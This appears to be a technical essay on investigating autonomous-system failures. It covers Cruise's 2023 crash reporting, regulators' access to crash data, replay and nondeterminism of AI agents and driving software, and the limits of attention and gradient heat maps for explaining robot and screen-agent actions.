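After the San Francisco crash of October 2023, Cruise quickly received and understood the car's data, but the failure was in what it told others. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had stopped and then dragged the pedestrian.

That day Cruise met officials from the San Francisco mayor's office, the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and NHTSA. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed these meetings for Cruise and interviewed 88 people. In a summary of the review, Cruise acknowledges that its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but never mentioned the dragging aloud. The staff planned to let the video "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly.

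The DMV gave a less favourable account. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the second movement. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* likewise describes the original footage as ending when the taxi first stopped. Cruise did show journalists a shorter video before its staff knew about the dragging, but afterwards it did not send them the longer one or correct its press statement.

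The written reports are easier to judge because they don't depend on an internet connection. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, recounts that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. An updated report the next month included it. Smith writes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel found Cruise added it at General Motors' urging.

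Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, and its chief executive and several other leaders left. After reviewing its earlier reports, it amended four of them to add necessary details about what the driving system did. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and two months later it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The criminal charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

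Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead officials in its briefings. That finding is compatible with the criminal charge, which concerned a written report, but together they are a reason not to treat a company-commissioned review as conclusive.

### What US investigators can obtain

NHTSA's main source of crash information is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under a 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill or hospitalize someone, and must file monthly reports of many less serious crashes involving automated driving systems.

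The report is a form with a written narrative. A company does not have to attach its sensor recordings or object log, although NHTSA can demand them if it opens an investigation. Otherwise, the agency depends on the company's description, and Cruise's first reports show how much a description can omit.

The public sees less of the crash reports than NHTSA does. The agency has let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These fields are the most likely to help an outsider work out what the system perceived. Without the narrative, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist at 20 mph in daylight but not whether the car braked.

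The NTSB investigates far fewer crashes, in much more depth. It can invite a manufacturer to join an investigation as a "party". The company supplies engineers and data, and agrees not to release information about the investigation without permission. Lawyers and people claiming damages can't take part. The NTSB can also subpoena proprietary files, but investigators often need the company's software or knowledge to decode them.

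That arrangement gives the NTSB expertise it would struggle to find elsewhere, but makes it rely on a company with a stake in the outcome. The arrangement can also fail. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. The NTSB removed the company because it had released information about the crash.

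Families can't rely on the NTSB's probable-cause findings in damages suits, because federal law excludes them. Judge Bloom kept such findings about an earlier crash out of the *Benavides* trial. Victims therefore need the underlying data, and often have to get it from the company they are suing.

### Proposals for independent access

The most modest proposal is to extend an existing rule that requires a US carmaker that fits a conventional event data recorder to make sure a tool for reading it is commercially available. If the rule had covered the Autopilot computer, Riso could have had an independent laboratory read it in 2019. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB recommended that cars with automated controls record standard data about those controls and that this data be readily available to its own investigators and to NHTSA. A stronger proposal is for the car to send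 a copy of its crash file to a regulator or another neutral custodian when it sends one to the manufacturer.

Companies object that detailed records would expose trade secrets. In 2025, when the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for unredacted crash reports, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to compare the performance of its software versions. The concern is reasonable for a full object log, which may reveal a lot about how the software works, but less convincing for some of what companies withhold. Smith points out that the public version of Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash redacts even the number of outward camera views. The objection also applies mostly to publication, and courts already let opposing experts examine confidential material under orders that forbid them to share it.

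Privacy is a better reason for caution, because the footage may include bystanders, number plates and the driver's home. Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in a car's event recorder belongs to the owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations. The Act was written for recorders inside cars, and it probably doesn't give an owner the same control over a snapshot on a manufacturer's server. But privacy can't justify letting only the manufacturer read the footage, since the manufacturer already has it.

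The cost depends on how much a rule requires. Keeping all raw sensor data would be very expensive, and so would maintaining decoding tools for every software version. A copy of a crash file that the car already uploads would cost much less. But a central archive would be an attractive target for hackers, and unauthorized people could get hold of any tool that can open the files.

A receipt for each crash upload would avoid most of these problems. The car could send its owner and the regulator the file's name, the time, the server's confirmation and a hash like those in the chained logs described earlier. None of this would reveal footage or software. The Key Largo car had stored nearly all of it, including a checksum and the file's location on the server, but only on a chip that the police couldn't read. With a receipt in 2019, Riso could have asked for the file by name, and Tesla could hardly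 have concluded that the car never sent it.

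## Replaying recorded input

Investigators who have a system's recorded input can run it again as well as read it. But people use "replay" for at least four procedures, and a company that offers "a replay of the crash" could mean any of them.

Playback shows a recording to a person. An exact re-run feeds the recorded input to the same version of the software. A re-run with changed software feeds the same input to a different version, usually a newer one. In closed-loop simulation, engineers rebuild the scene so that the system's new actions change what its sensors pick up next.

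| Procedure | What someone must have saved | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Time-stamped footage or sensor data | Exposure, and input if the file is the one the model received |
| Exact re-run | The exact input, software version, settings, random numbers and any memory carried over from earlier | Input after cropping and resizing; availability, if the re-run matches the original |
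| Re-run with changed software | The exact input and the changed version | No level for the original run, only what the changed version does with that input |
| Closed-loop simulation | Sensor data, calibration, and the positions of the machine and everything moving near it | Whether a different action would have changed the outcome |

An exact re-run also supplies the baseline for a test of authority, which compares it with runs on edited input.

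Some tools make replay perfectly repeatable by returning saved outputs instead of running the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. In the paper's test, 20 full replays gave identical results and made no model calls. Full replay is useful for checking the code between the calls, but it doesn't show how a model interpreted a screenshot. *Chronicle*'s "cut-point" replay is closer to what an auditor needs because it runs chosen steps live and takes the rest from the record. An investigator could keep every recorded screenshot and rerun only the model call that produced the bad click.

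### Why the same input can produce a different action

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often failures recur when a run is repeated. They repeated 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks, with the model's temperature set to zero so that it always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of one). Complete re-runs reproduced the same failure 68 percent of the time, but all three re-runs reproduced it in only 41 percent of cases. When they supplied the recorded results up to a chosen step and ran the system live from there, these figures rose to 81 and 52 percent.

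Complete re-runs seldom succeeded either, solving no more than 6.9 percent of the tasks within three attempts. Most re-runs that didn't repeat the original failure must therefore have failed in some other way. An investigator who relied on one of these could spend a long time on the wrong fault.

Deliberate randomness is the simplest cause, but customers can't always switch it off. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its programming interface no longer accepts a temperature setting.

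Rounding is another cause, and it remains at temperature zero. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The result for one customer therefore depends on how busy the server is. In the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

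The type of graphics processor can also change a model's output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small language models on three types of processor. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least two of the processors. Changing the processor typically shifted the gap between the top two tokens by about 0.06 in log-probability. A shift of that size in the wrong direction is enough to reverse an agent's choice if it prefers "Cancel" to "Delete" by 51 percent to 49, but makes no practical difference if it prefers "Cancel" by 99 to 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly finds a significant effect for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. But an agent that reasons at length before clicking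 makes hundreds of these choices, and a reversal at any of them can change the rest of its reasoning.

These experiments used text, but a model that reads screenshots performs the same kind of arithmetic. Engineers who run the model themselves can keep the order of the additions constant. Thinking Machines Lab did this and got 1,000 identical answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a later version of the method. An investigator using a hosted model usually cannot control the order.

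Timing causes similar trouble in robots and vehicles. Many run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which passes messages between separate programs. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) explains that the order the programs run in depends on computing times and network delays. For example, a detector might normally deliver its object list 5 milliseconds before the planner starts. If the list takes 6 milliseconds longer in the re-run, the planner works from the previous list, which may not yet contain the pedestrian. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 repeats of the same driving simulation gave varying results even without simulated sensor noise, partly because of such timing differences.

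*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) removes the variation by making every program read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times. *RSLCPP* (2026) describes another method, which usually needs no changes to the robot's code. Both methods make re-runs match one another, but the re-runs may not match what happened in the accident. To reproduce the original order, investigators would need a log of which message each program read at each step.

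The software may also depend on something outside the recorded input. Chawla and Koul give clocks and databases as examples. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, a model's prompt template inserted the current date. When tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6 percent of problems to appear to differ between processors. A driving system's tracker carries information forward from earlier input, so a re-run of the Cruise crash that began ten seconds before the impact would lack most of the pedestrian's tracking history.

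Finally, customers may no longer have access to the model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and requests to it now fail. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December and may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Its *Deprecation notice* set a July shutdown date for one such model, computer-use-preview. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access after a shutdown, so a re-run may still be possible with the company's help. Hosted models can also change without announcement. *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation for a recorder of agent runs, describes an engineer's complaint that a run worked one day and failed the next, and that the earlier run could not be replayed.

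Removing randomness from the model does not make a computer-use agent repeatable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) describes tests in which agents repeated the same desktop tasks. One strong agent solved about 78 percent of them at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent in all ten. The researchers then ran three smaller models at temperature zero with the order of floating-point additions fixed. One of these, UI-TARS-1.5, averaged 29 percent success per run but solved only 20.5 percent of tasks in all three runs; the two figures would be equal if its runs were fully repeatable. Part of the remaining variation probably came from the screen. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks that Claude solved in all three runs from 61 to 56 percent, but barely affected another model, Kimi.

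### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose an agent deleted a folder, and an investigator repeats the step 20 times without seeing another deletion. This does not show that something was different on the day, because the same conditions may lead to a deletion only occasionally. If the agent deletes the folder with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 20 runs without a deletion is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14, so at 95 percent confidence the investigator can rule out only probabilities above about 14 percent. Ruling out probabilities above 1 percent takes 299 runs without a deletion. An agent that deletes a folder on 1 percent of runs and performs the step a thousand times a day would delete about ten folders daily.

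The calculation assumes the runs are independent. Twenty runs of a local model with the same random seed may be twenty copies of one result. Runs sent to a hosted model within the same minute may also share server conditions that were absent on the day of the incident.

Twenty replays give only a rough estimate of how often an agent repeats an action. If the agent deletes the folder in 3 of 20 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true deletion rate runs from about 5 to 36 percent. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reports how often a replayed action matches the original and gives confidence intervals for the effects it measures, instead of declaring a run reproduced or not.

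Shah also uses repetition to find the step that determined the outcome. The method keeps the recorded run up to a given step, has the agent make that step's decision again many times, and counts how often the run still ends badly. Early steps can appear important because repeating them also repeats every later decision, so Shah picks the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a statistically clear difference. If an agent issues an improper refund, this is often the step where it decided to give the refund, rather than the later call to the payment tool that carried out the decision. So far, Shah has validated the method on small artificial examples with known causes.

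Investigators also have to decide what counts as the same action. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that quarantined a faulty trade record in all three trials but also escalated the case to a person in only one. Someone who compared only the final decisions would count this as perfect agreement.

### Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash

The best-known replay in a driving investigation used revised software. NTSB investigators asked how Uber's changes to its system would have affected the Tempe crash. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version and reported that it would have correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also said the new version would have predicted that she would cross the car's path and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

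The simulated braking is physically plausible. Four seconds before impact the car was roughly 78 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, so a gentle deceleration of about 2.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But once the simulated car brakes, its position no longer matches the recorded data. After three seconds at that deceleration, it would be almost 12 metres behind the point where the real car's lidar recorded the data for that moment. The NTSB's report doesn't describe how the simulation handled this mismatch. The new version's detection and classification are the most reliable part of the result because they came before any braking.

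The simulation does not show why the original software failed, because the September version differed in too many ways. Uber had changed how the system combined data from its sensors, made it keep an object's past positions after reclassifying the object, removed the one-second pause before emergency braking, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and made other changes. Keeping past positions would help the software predict the woman's path, but it wouldn't obviously help it recognise her as a pedestrian. The better recognition probably came from the sensor changes or from a change the report doesn't list.

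To explain the original failure, investigators could have first replayed the input through version 2018.071.3p1, which was on the car that night. If it reproduced the recorded sequence of classifications and predictions, they could then have changed one thing at a time. Replaying the input through a version that differed only in keeping past positions would have tested whether losing them was enough to cause the late response. The NTSB's report does not describe any such tests.

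Uber also ran the test itself. It chose the version and the settings, and it had held the crash data for months. Nothing suggests that its engineers adjusted the software to pass this one recording, but an outsider could not have ruled it out. A version that constantly braked for false alarms would also have passed. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then its road tests ran at no more than 25 mph, well below the Tempe car's speed, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. An independent laboratory with both versions could have run them on the crash data and on recordings of many uneventful night drives at the Tempe car's speed.

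### Rebuilding the scene

To find out what would have happened after the car braked, engineers need sensor data from places the car never reached. They can build the scene by hand in a simulator or use neural rendering to reconstruct it from the log.

The reconstruction starts from recorded images and the exact position of the camera for each. Software represents the scene as points or small blobs in space, each with a colour and an opacity. To compute one pixel, it follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it:

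C = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, where Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour at the i-th point on the line, αᵢ is its opacity, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of that point. The software adjusts the colours and opacities until the computed images closely match the recorded ones. It usually models moving objects separately, so that engineers can reposition them or add an obstacle.

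The simulation then runs in a loop. The driving system receives a rendered image and issues a command, a model of the car's physics computes the new position, and the renderer produces the next image from that position.

The simulation can be wrong in several ways. The images are most reliable close to the recorded path, because the software has to guess at surfaces that no camera recorded. If the simulated car swerves two metres to the left, it may face a side of a parked van that the real car's cameras never recorded. People are harder to reconstruct than cars because their limbs move. Lidar and radar need their own models of how signals reflect. The other road users also tend to follow their recorded paths, even if the simulated car brakes and a real pedestrian might have stopped in response.

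If engineers use the car's own object list to separate moving objects from the background, a pedestrian whom the software failed to track may be reconstructed as a blur in the background. The reconstruction would then be least accurate in the part of the scene under investigation. Engineers can check for this by rendering the scene along the car's original path and running the same driving software on the real and rendered images. If the software detects the pedestrian in one set but not the other, engineers can't use the simulation to determine whether the system could have detected her.

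Hand-built simulators have their own inconsistencies. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares the path one lane-keeping system takes on the same road in three simulators, and the paths differ noticeably. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, were potentially inconsistent from run to run. A single simulated stop is therefore weak evidence that the real car would have stopped.

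### Applications that cannot be rewound

Replaying a computer-use agent's log also works only until the agent acts differently than it did in the original run. An investigator can resend the recorded screenshot to see whether the model clicks "Delete" again. If the model clicks "Cancel" instead, the log has no screenshot of what would have come next.

Going back to the live application rarely helps. The price may have changed, the item may have sold out, and the website may have a new layout. Repeating the steps could also place a second order or send a second payment.

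A snapshot of a virtual machine saves a simulated computer's disk and memory, so an investigator can repeatedly restore its local software with the same open windows and files. But it doesn't restore the servers the computer was connected to, and it is only useful if someone took it before the incident. Saved server responses can stand in for the servers during a replay, but not if the agent opens a page that nobody saved.

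Another option is to rebuild the application. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,570 recordings of people using real apps to build 50 working imitations that can be reset. The system combines the recordings of each app into a single description of its pages, data and rules. It then generates the imitation and replays the recordings to find mistakes. On 200 recorded tasks in ten apps, 91.1 percent passed all six checks, which covered intermediate effects as well as the final result. The best alternative method reached 59.8 percent.

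The intermediate checks matter for an audit. In one real app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation, and the setting changes only after the user confirms. An imitation built by another method switched the setting off at the first tap. Both ended in the same state, but an investigator using that imitation could not find out whether the agent had read the confirmation.

Wang and colleagues built their imitations to train agents, and some of their design choices make the imitations less useful for investigations. The recordings contain only tasks that people completed successfully. If the recordings don't show what a control does, the imitation displays the control but leaves it inactive. An agent under investigation has usually done something that successful users did not do, so its mistaken click may well be on a control that is inactive in the imitation.

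EchoPath, a system that Zhao and colleagues built to repeat successful tasks, replays an agent's saved clicks. It finds each saved target on the current screen by matching its picture, because the old coordinates fail if a window has moved. This can show that the steps still work, but it does not involve the model's original view of the screen.

### Repeating a robot's episode

An investigator can feed a robot's logged camera frames and joint readings back to the model, much like resending a screenshot to a computer-using agent, and compare the new commands with the recorded ones. If the robot reached for the wrong cup, this can show whether the model makes that mistake consistently, as long as the log contains the exact images the model received.

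Sending the recorded commands to the real arm doesn't run the model, so a failure is evidence about the scene or the mechanics. The arm will repeat its movements closely, but if the cup is two centimetres from its old position, the gripper may miss it.

For a closed-loop test, engineers can either set up the real scene again or build a simulated copy. The copy must reproduce the scene's physical properties as well as its appearance. Whether a cup slips, for example, depends on its weight and surface friction, which cameras don't record. Even an exact starting position doesn't guarantee the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model, may produce different motions from the same instruction and starting scene in simulation. Each small difference changes the next camera image, so the differences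 can grow and change the outcome. Robot episodes, like mouse clicks, therefore need repeated runs.

### Watching with the outcome known

Playback needs no model and almost no computing, which makes it the easiest replay to misread. The viewer may have a better view than the machine did. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from both the car and a school surveillance camera. The child got out of a waiting car on the side away from the approaching Waymo, then ran into the road between two vehicles. Someone watching the school's video might notice her well before the Waymo's sensors could have detected her.

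Viewers can also see less in a recording than the sensors detected, as with the Tempe footage. To avoid both mistakes, investigators should compare the footage with when each sensor first returned a signal.

Knowing the outcome distorts judgment even when the evidence is the same. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people to judge a city's precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who did not know whether a flood would happen thought it too unlikely to justify further precautions. Most of those who knew it had happened judged the city's decision not to take them negligent. A procedure designed to reduce the effect made no significant difference. The participants worked from written and spoken evidence, but people who watch a crash video also know the outcome.

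Slow motion also distorts how people judge a recording. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports that people who watched real surveillance footage of a fatal shooting in slow motion judged the act more intentional than those who watched it at normal speed, partly because they felt that the gunman had had more time to act. The effect persisted even when viewers knew how much time had really passed, and showing them both speeds reduced it without removing it. A driving system has no intentions in that sense, but a reviewer deciding whether the system should have braked could easily get the same impression of extra time.

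An investigator can reduce bias in reviewers' judgments by showing them the clip at normal speed, from the machine's own camera, before they learn what happened. The clip should stop before the collision and be mixed with others in which nothing went wrong. Reviewers would mark the moment they would have braked, and the investigator could then compare those moments with the system's log.

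## Attention and gradient maps

Investigators who have the model's weights can also use an exact re-run to record the numbers inside the network. They often turn these numbers into an attribution heat map of the camera frame or screenshot. In tests on robots, cars and screen agents, these maps have often been a poor guide to what would change the action, even though they are easy to make and look convincing.

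### How to make a heat map

Most current VLAs and computer-use models are transformers. A transformer divides an image into small squares called patches and represents each as a token, which is a list of numbers. It also has tokens for the words of the instruction and, in many VLAs, for the actions. In each layer, tokens gather information from other tokens in proportions called attention weights. The weight from action token i to patch j is

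aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The network computes the vector qᵢ from token i and the vector kⱼ from token j, each of length d. The weights aᵢⱼ are normalized over every token j that i can attend to, so they add up to 1. The action token i then receives Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ, the "value", is the information that token j passes on. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

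The simplest map averages the weights over all L layers, H heads and N action tokens:

M(j) = (1/LHN) Σ a(l, h, i, j), summed over l, h and i

Averaging ignores indirect routes. If patch 3 gathers information from patch 1 in the first layer and the action token attends to patch 3 in the second, patch 1 may have influenced the action, but patch 3 gets the credit. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows these routes by multiplying the layers' attention matrices:

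R = Ãₗ … Ã₂Ã₁, where Ã = ½(A + I)

A is a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over heads. The identity matrix I accounts for the information each token keeps from the previous layer.

Neither method accounts for the information a patch passes on. Gradient weighting is meant to do so by multiplying each attention weight a by the gradient ∂s/∂a, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change a score s for the action, such as its log-probability. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient's absolute value, while *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) keeps only positive products. The choice matters if a car drives on even though a pedestrian made braking slightly more likely. The pedestrian lowered the score for driving on, so keeping only positive products leaves the pedestrian off the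 map.

Suppose a robot's image has three patches, showing a cup, a bowl and bare table. In layer 1, the cup and bowl patches each attend only to themselves, and the table patch attends only to the cup. The table below lists the action token's own weights. For gradient weighting, suppose layer 1's weights barely affect the score and the gradients in layer 2 are 0.5 for the cup, 2.0 for the bowl and 0.1 for the table.

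| Patch | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Average | Rollout | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Bowl | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Bare table | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The cup's rollout score is the sum of 0.075 from layer 1, 0.15 from layer 2, and 0.15 that reaches the action token through the table patch. The 0.25 missing from the rollout column is what the action token keeps from itself. Averaging ranks the table first, rollout the cup, and gradient weighting the bowl. An investigator with only one of these maps could attribute the same motion to the table, the cup, or the bowl, depending on the map.

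### When the action starts as noise

Many newer VLAs generate actions with a diffusion or flow-matching head, which starts with random numbers and refines them into a motion over several steps, using the image and instruction each time. These models have no action-token probability to use as the score, and they produce a new set of attention weights at every step. Attention rollout doesn't work on these weights because it needs square matrices, in which the same tokens attend and receive attention. Here, a short list of action tokens attends to a much longer list of image and word tokens.

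Agrawal and colleagues designed GRAF-VLA for such models and tested it on Evo-1, which plans 50 actions over 32 refinement steps. Their score is the sum of the squared size of the action head's output across all steps. They make a gradient-weighted map for each step and average the maps. They separately trace attention through the language model that processes the image before the action head receives it. In the final map, they give the language model's attention 90 percent of the weight and the action head's map 10 percent.

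These choices limit what a map can explain. Because the score measures the size of the output, a patch that changed the motion's direction but not its size could get almost no credit. The map also covers all 50 planned actions, although the robot carries out only the first 14 or 15 before it takes a new picture.

To test the maps, Agrawal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked patches throughout an episode, or kept only those patches, and counted how often the robot still completed its task. They compared the maps with random patches and with plain attention averages over either the early layers or all layers, adapted from *Look Before Acting* (2026). The figures below are success rates in percent on two sets of simulated tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO.

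| Test | Random patches | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% removed (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% removed (lower is better) | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |

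GRAF-VLA found patches that mattered, and on Meta-World it was much better than plain attention. On LIBERO, the early-layer attention average did better in both tests, although GRAF-VLA matched or beat it when more patches were kept. GRAF-VLA's settings were also tuned on the same kind of test, with different random seeds, while the attention averages kept their published settings.

An investigator usually wants to explain one action, and GRAF-VLA had no clear advantage at that task. Plain attention did slightly better on both benchmarks in tests of how much removing patches changed a single planned motion. On Meta-World, removing the top 40 percent of patches changed the motion by 19.0 units using plain attention's ranking and 18.1 using GRAF-VLA's.

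Some individual maps are hard to interpret. At the start of an episode with the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", the most relevant word was "bowl", but the brightest object in the map was a bottle. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the bottle may have mattered as an obstacle. If the robot had knocked the bottle over, an investigator could easily have taken the same map as proof that it had mistaken the bottle for the bowl.

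Several maps also highlight an empty corner of the image. Vision transformers are known to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own, which the paper gives as the likely reason but didn't test directly. If that is right, the network uses the corner's token, but what the camera recorded there is irrelevant.

### Attention on the right objects

Shi, Ren and colleagues (*VLA-Trace*, 2026) measured whether attention falls on the objects a robot needs, then tested separately whether the robot depends on those objects. They compared two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on ten long LIBERO tasks, using three measures of attention. Attention mass is the share of image attention that falls on the robot and the task's objects. Overlap is the area shared by those regions and the tenth of image patches that receive the most attention, divided by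 the total area the two cover. The peak-hit rate is how often the patch with the most attention lies on the robot or a task object.

| Measure | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on robot and objects | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Overlap with robot and objects | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Overlap with objects alone | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Peak-hit rate | 96% | 63% |

The overlap scores look low partly because the measure limits how high a small object can score. If an object covers 5 patches of a 256-patch image and all 5 are among the brightest 26, the overlap is only 5/26, or 0.19.

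The maps correctly indicated that the robot and the objects matter. Painting over the target object in the background colour lowered average success across four LIBERO task sets by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. Painting over the whole robot lowered it by 56 points for π0.5 and 69 for OpenVLA.

Attention maps were much less useful for predicting how the two models differ. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention from the action tokens to the image, π0.5's average success fell from 96.9 to 1.0 percent, while OpenVLA's fell only from 70.5 to 23.4 percent. Judging by the peak-hit rates, one might have expected OpenVLA to depend more on looking at the image while it generates an action. OpenVLA probably gets much of its visual information indirectly, through prompt tokens that have already gathered it from the image, and a map of direct attention doesn't show that route.

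Overlap was also a poor guide to which model relied more on seeing the robot. Adding the robot to the target region raised the overlap more for π0.5, but hiding the robot reduced OpenVLA's performance more. Blacking out the background lowered the models' performance by 25 and 30 points, so attention outside the robot and objects wasn't necessarily wasted.

In the task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", attention also shifted from the stove to the pot as the robot progressed, which looked like following instructions. But when the researchers changed the object named in an instruction, the policies often kept doing the original task. The shift may reflect a familiar sequence of movements as much as the words of the instruction.

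### The navigation audit

Sun and colleagues ran a larger test on eight robot navigation models. Each of the 7,228 samples pairs an instruction, such as "turn slight left and move towards the black chair", with images in which the landmark's exact outline is known. For each sample, they checked whether the map picked out the landmark and whether the model's next action was acceptable compared with a reference route.

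They counted a landmark as localised if the total score inside its outline ranked in the top 5 percent when compared with the same outline moved to other parts of the image. This is a sensible control, because a large sofa collects more of the score than a small lamp even if the map is random. The two answers give four outcomes:

| | Acceptable action | Unacceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark localised | The model may have used the landmark | The map found the landmark, but the action was still wrong |
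| Landmark not localised | The action was right for some other reason, or the map missed the landmark's influence | The model may have missed the landmark |

If models relied on landmarks and the maps showed it, localisation should be more common when the action is acceptable. The researchers measured this with a risk difference:

RD = P(localised | acceptable) − P(localised | unacceptable)

The risk difference was calculated 60 times, using attention, gradients and their product on current images, earlier images or both, depending on the model. Localisation rates ranged from 11.4 to 65.4 percent, well above the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. But the risk differences ranged only from −0.049 to +0.046, and 28 were positive and 32 negative. Only two of the 60 statistically supported a positive link, both from gradient maps of one model, StreamVLN.

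Changing the type of map, which is a setting in the mapping software, could even reverse an investigator's conclusion about a model. For Uni-NaVid, gradients gave positive differences for current images, earlier images and both together, while attention and attention × gradient gave negative ones.

The risk difference can be near zero even when the maps are accurate, because many routes continue straight ahead and a model can choose correctly without the landmark. For a more direct check, Sun and colleagues covered the landmark and compared the effect with that of covering an equal area elsewhere, a kind of test discussed in the next section. Landmarks with higher scores had only a weak tendency to have larger effects. The rank correlations ranged from 0.016 to 0.182, with a median of 0.047, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The edit may have left the landmark's outline visible, which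 could have weakened the correlations somewhat, but this seems unlikely to explain why they were so low.

### Attention that chooses the click

In some screen agents, the attention map determines by design where the agent clicks. *V2P* (2025) describes a method in which the model generates no coordinates and the agent clicks on the patch that receives the most attention. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) trains a model's attention for the same purpose. An investigator can also use the map to see which patch came second.

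Even so, such a map explains only where the agent clicked. In the "Delete" example, it would be brightest over the button whether or not the grey warning had affected the choice, because earlier layers could already have passed the warning's content to other tokens. Another limit, noted in *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026), is that one patch may cover the target, a neighbouring control and some background. If "Cancel" and "Delete" share a patch, the map can't separate them.

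Most screen agents write coordinates as text, and the evidence for these agents is thinner than for navigation robots. In *Decoupling What from Where*, Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026) examined small models trained on Android screens and measured the share of image attention that fell close to the correct target. This share would be 2.6 percent if attention were spread evenly. In their basic model, it was 3.8 percent for attention from the last token of the prompt and 11.7 percent for attention from the token just before the vertical coordinate.

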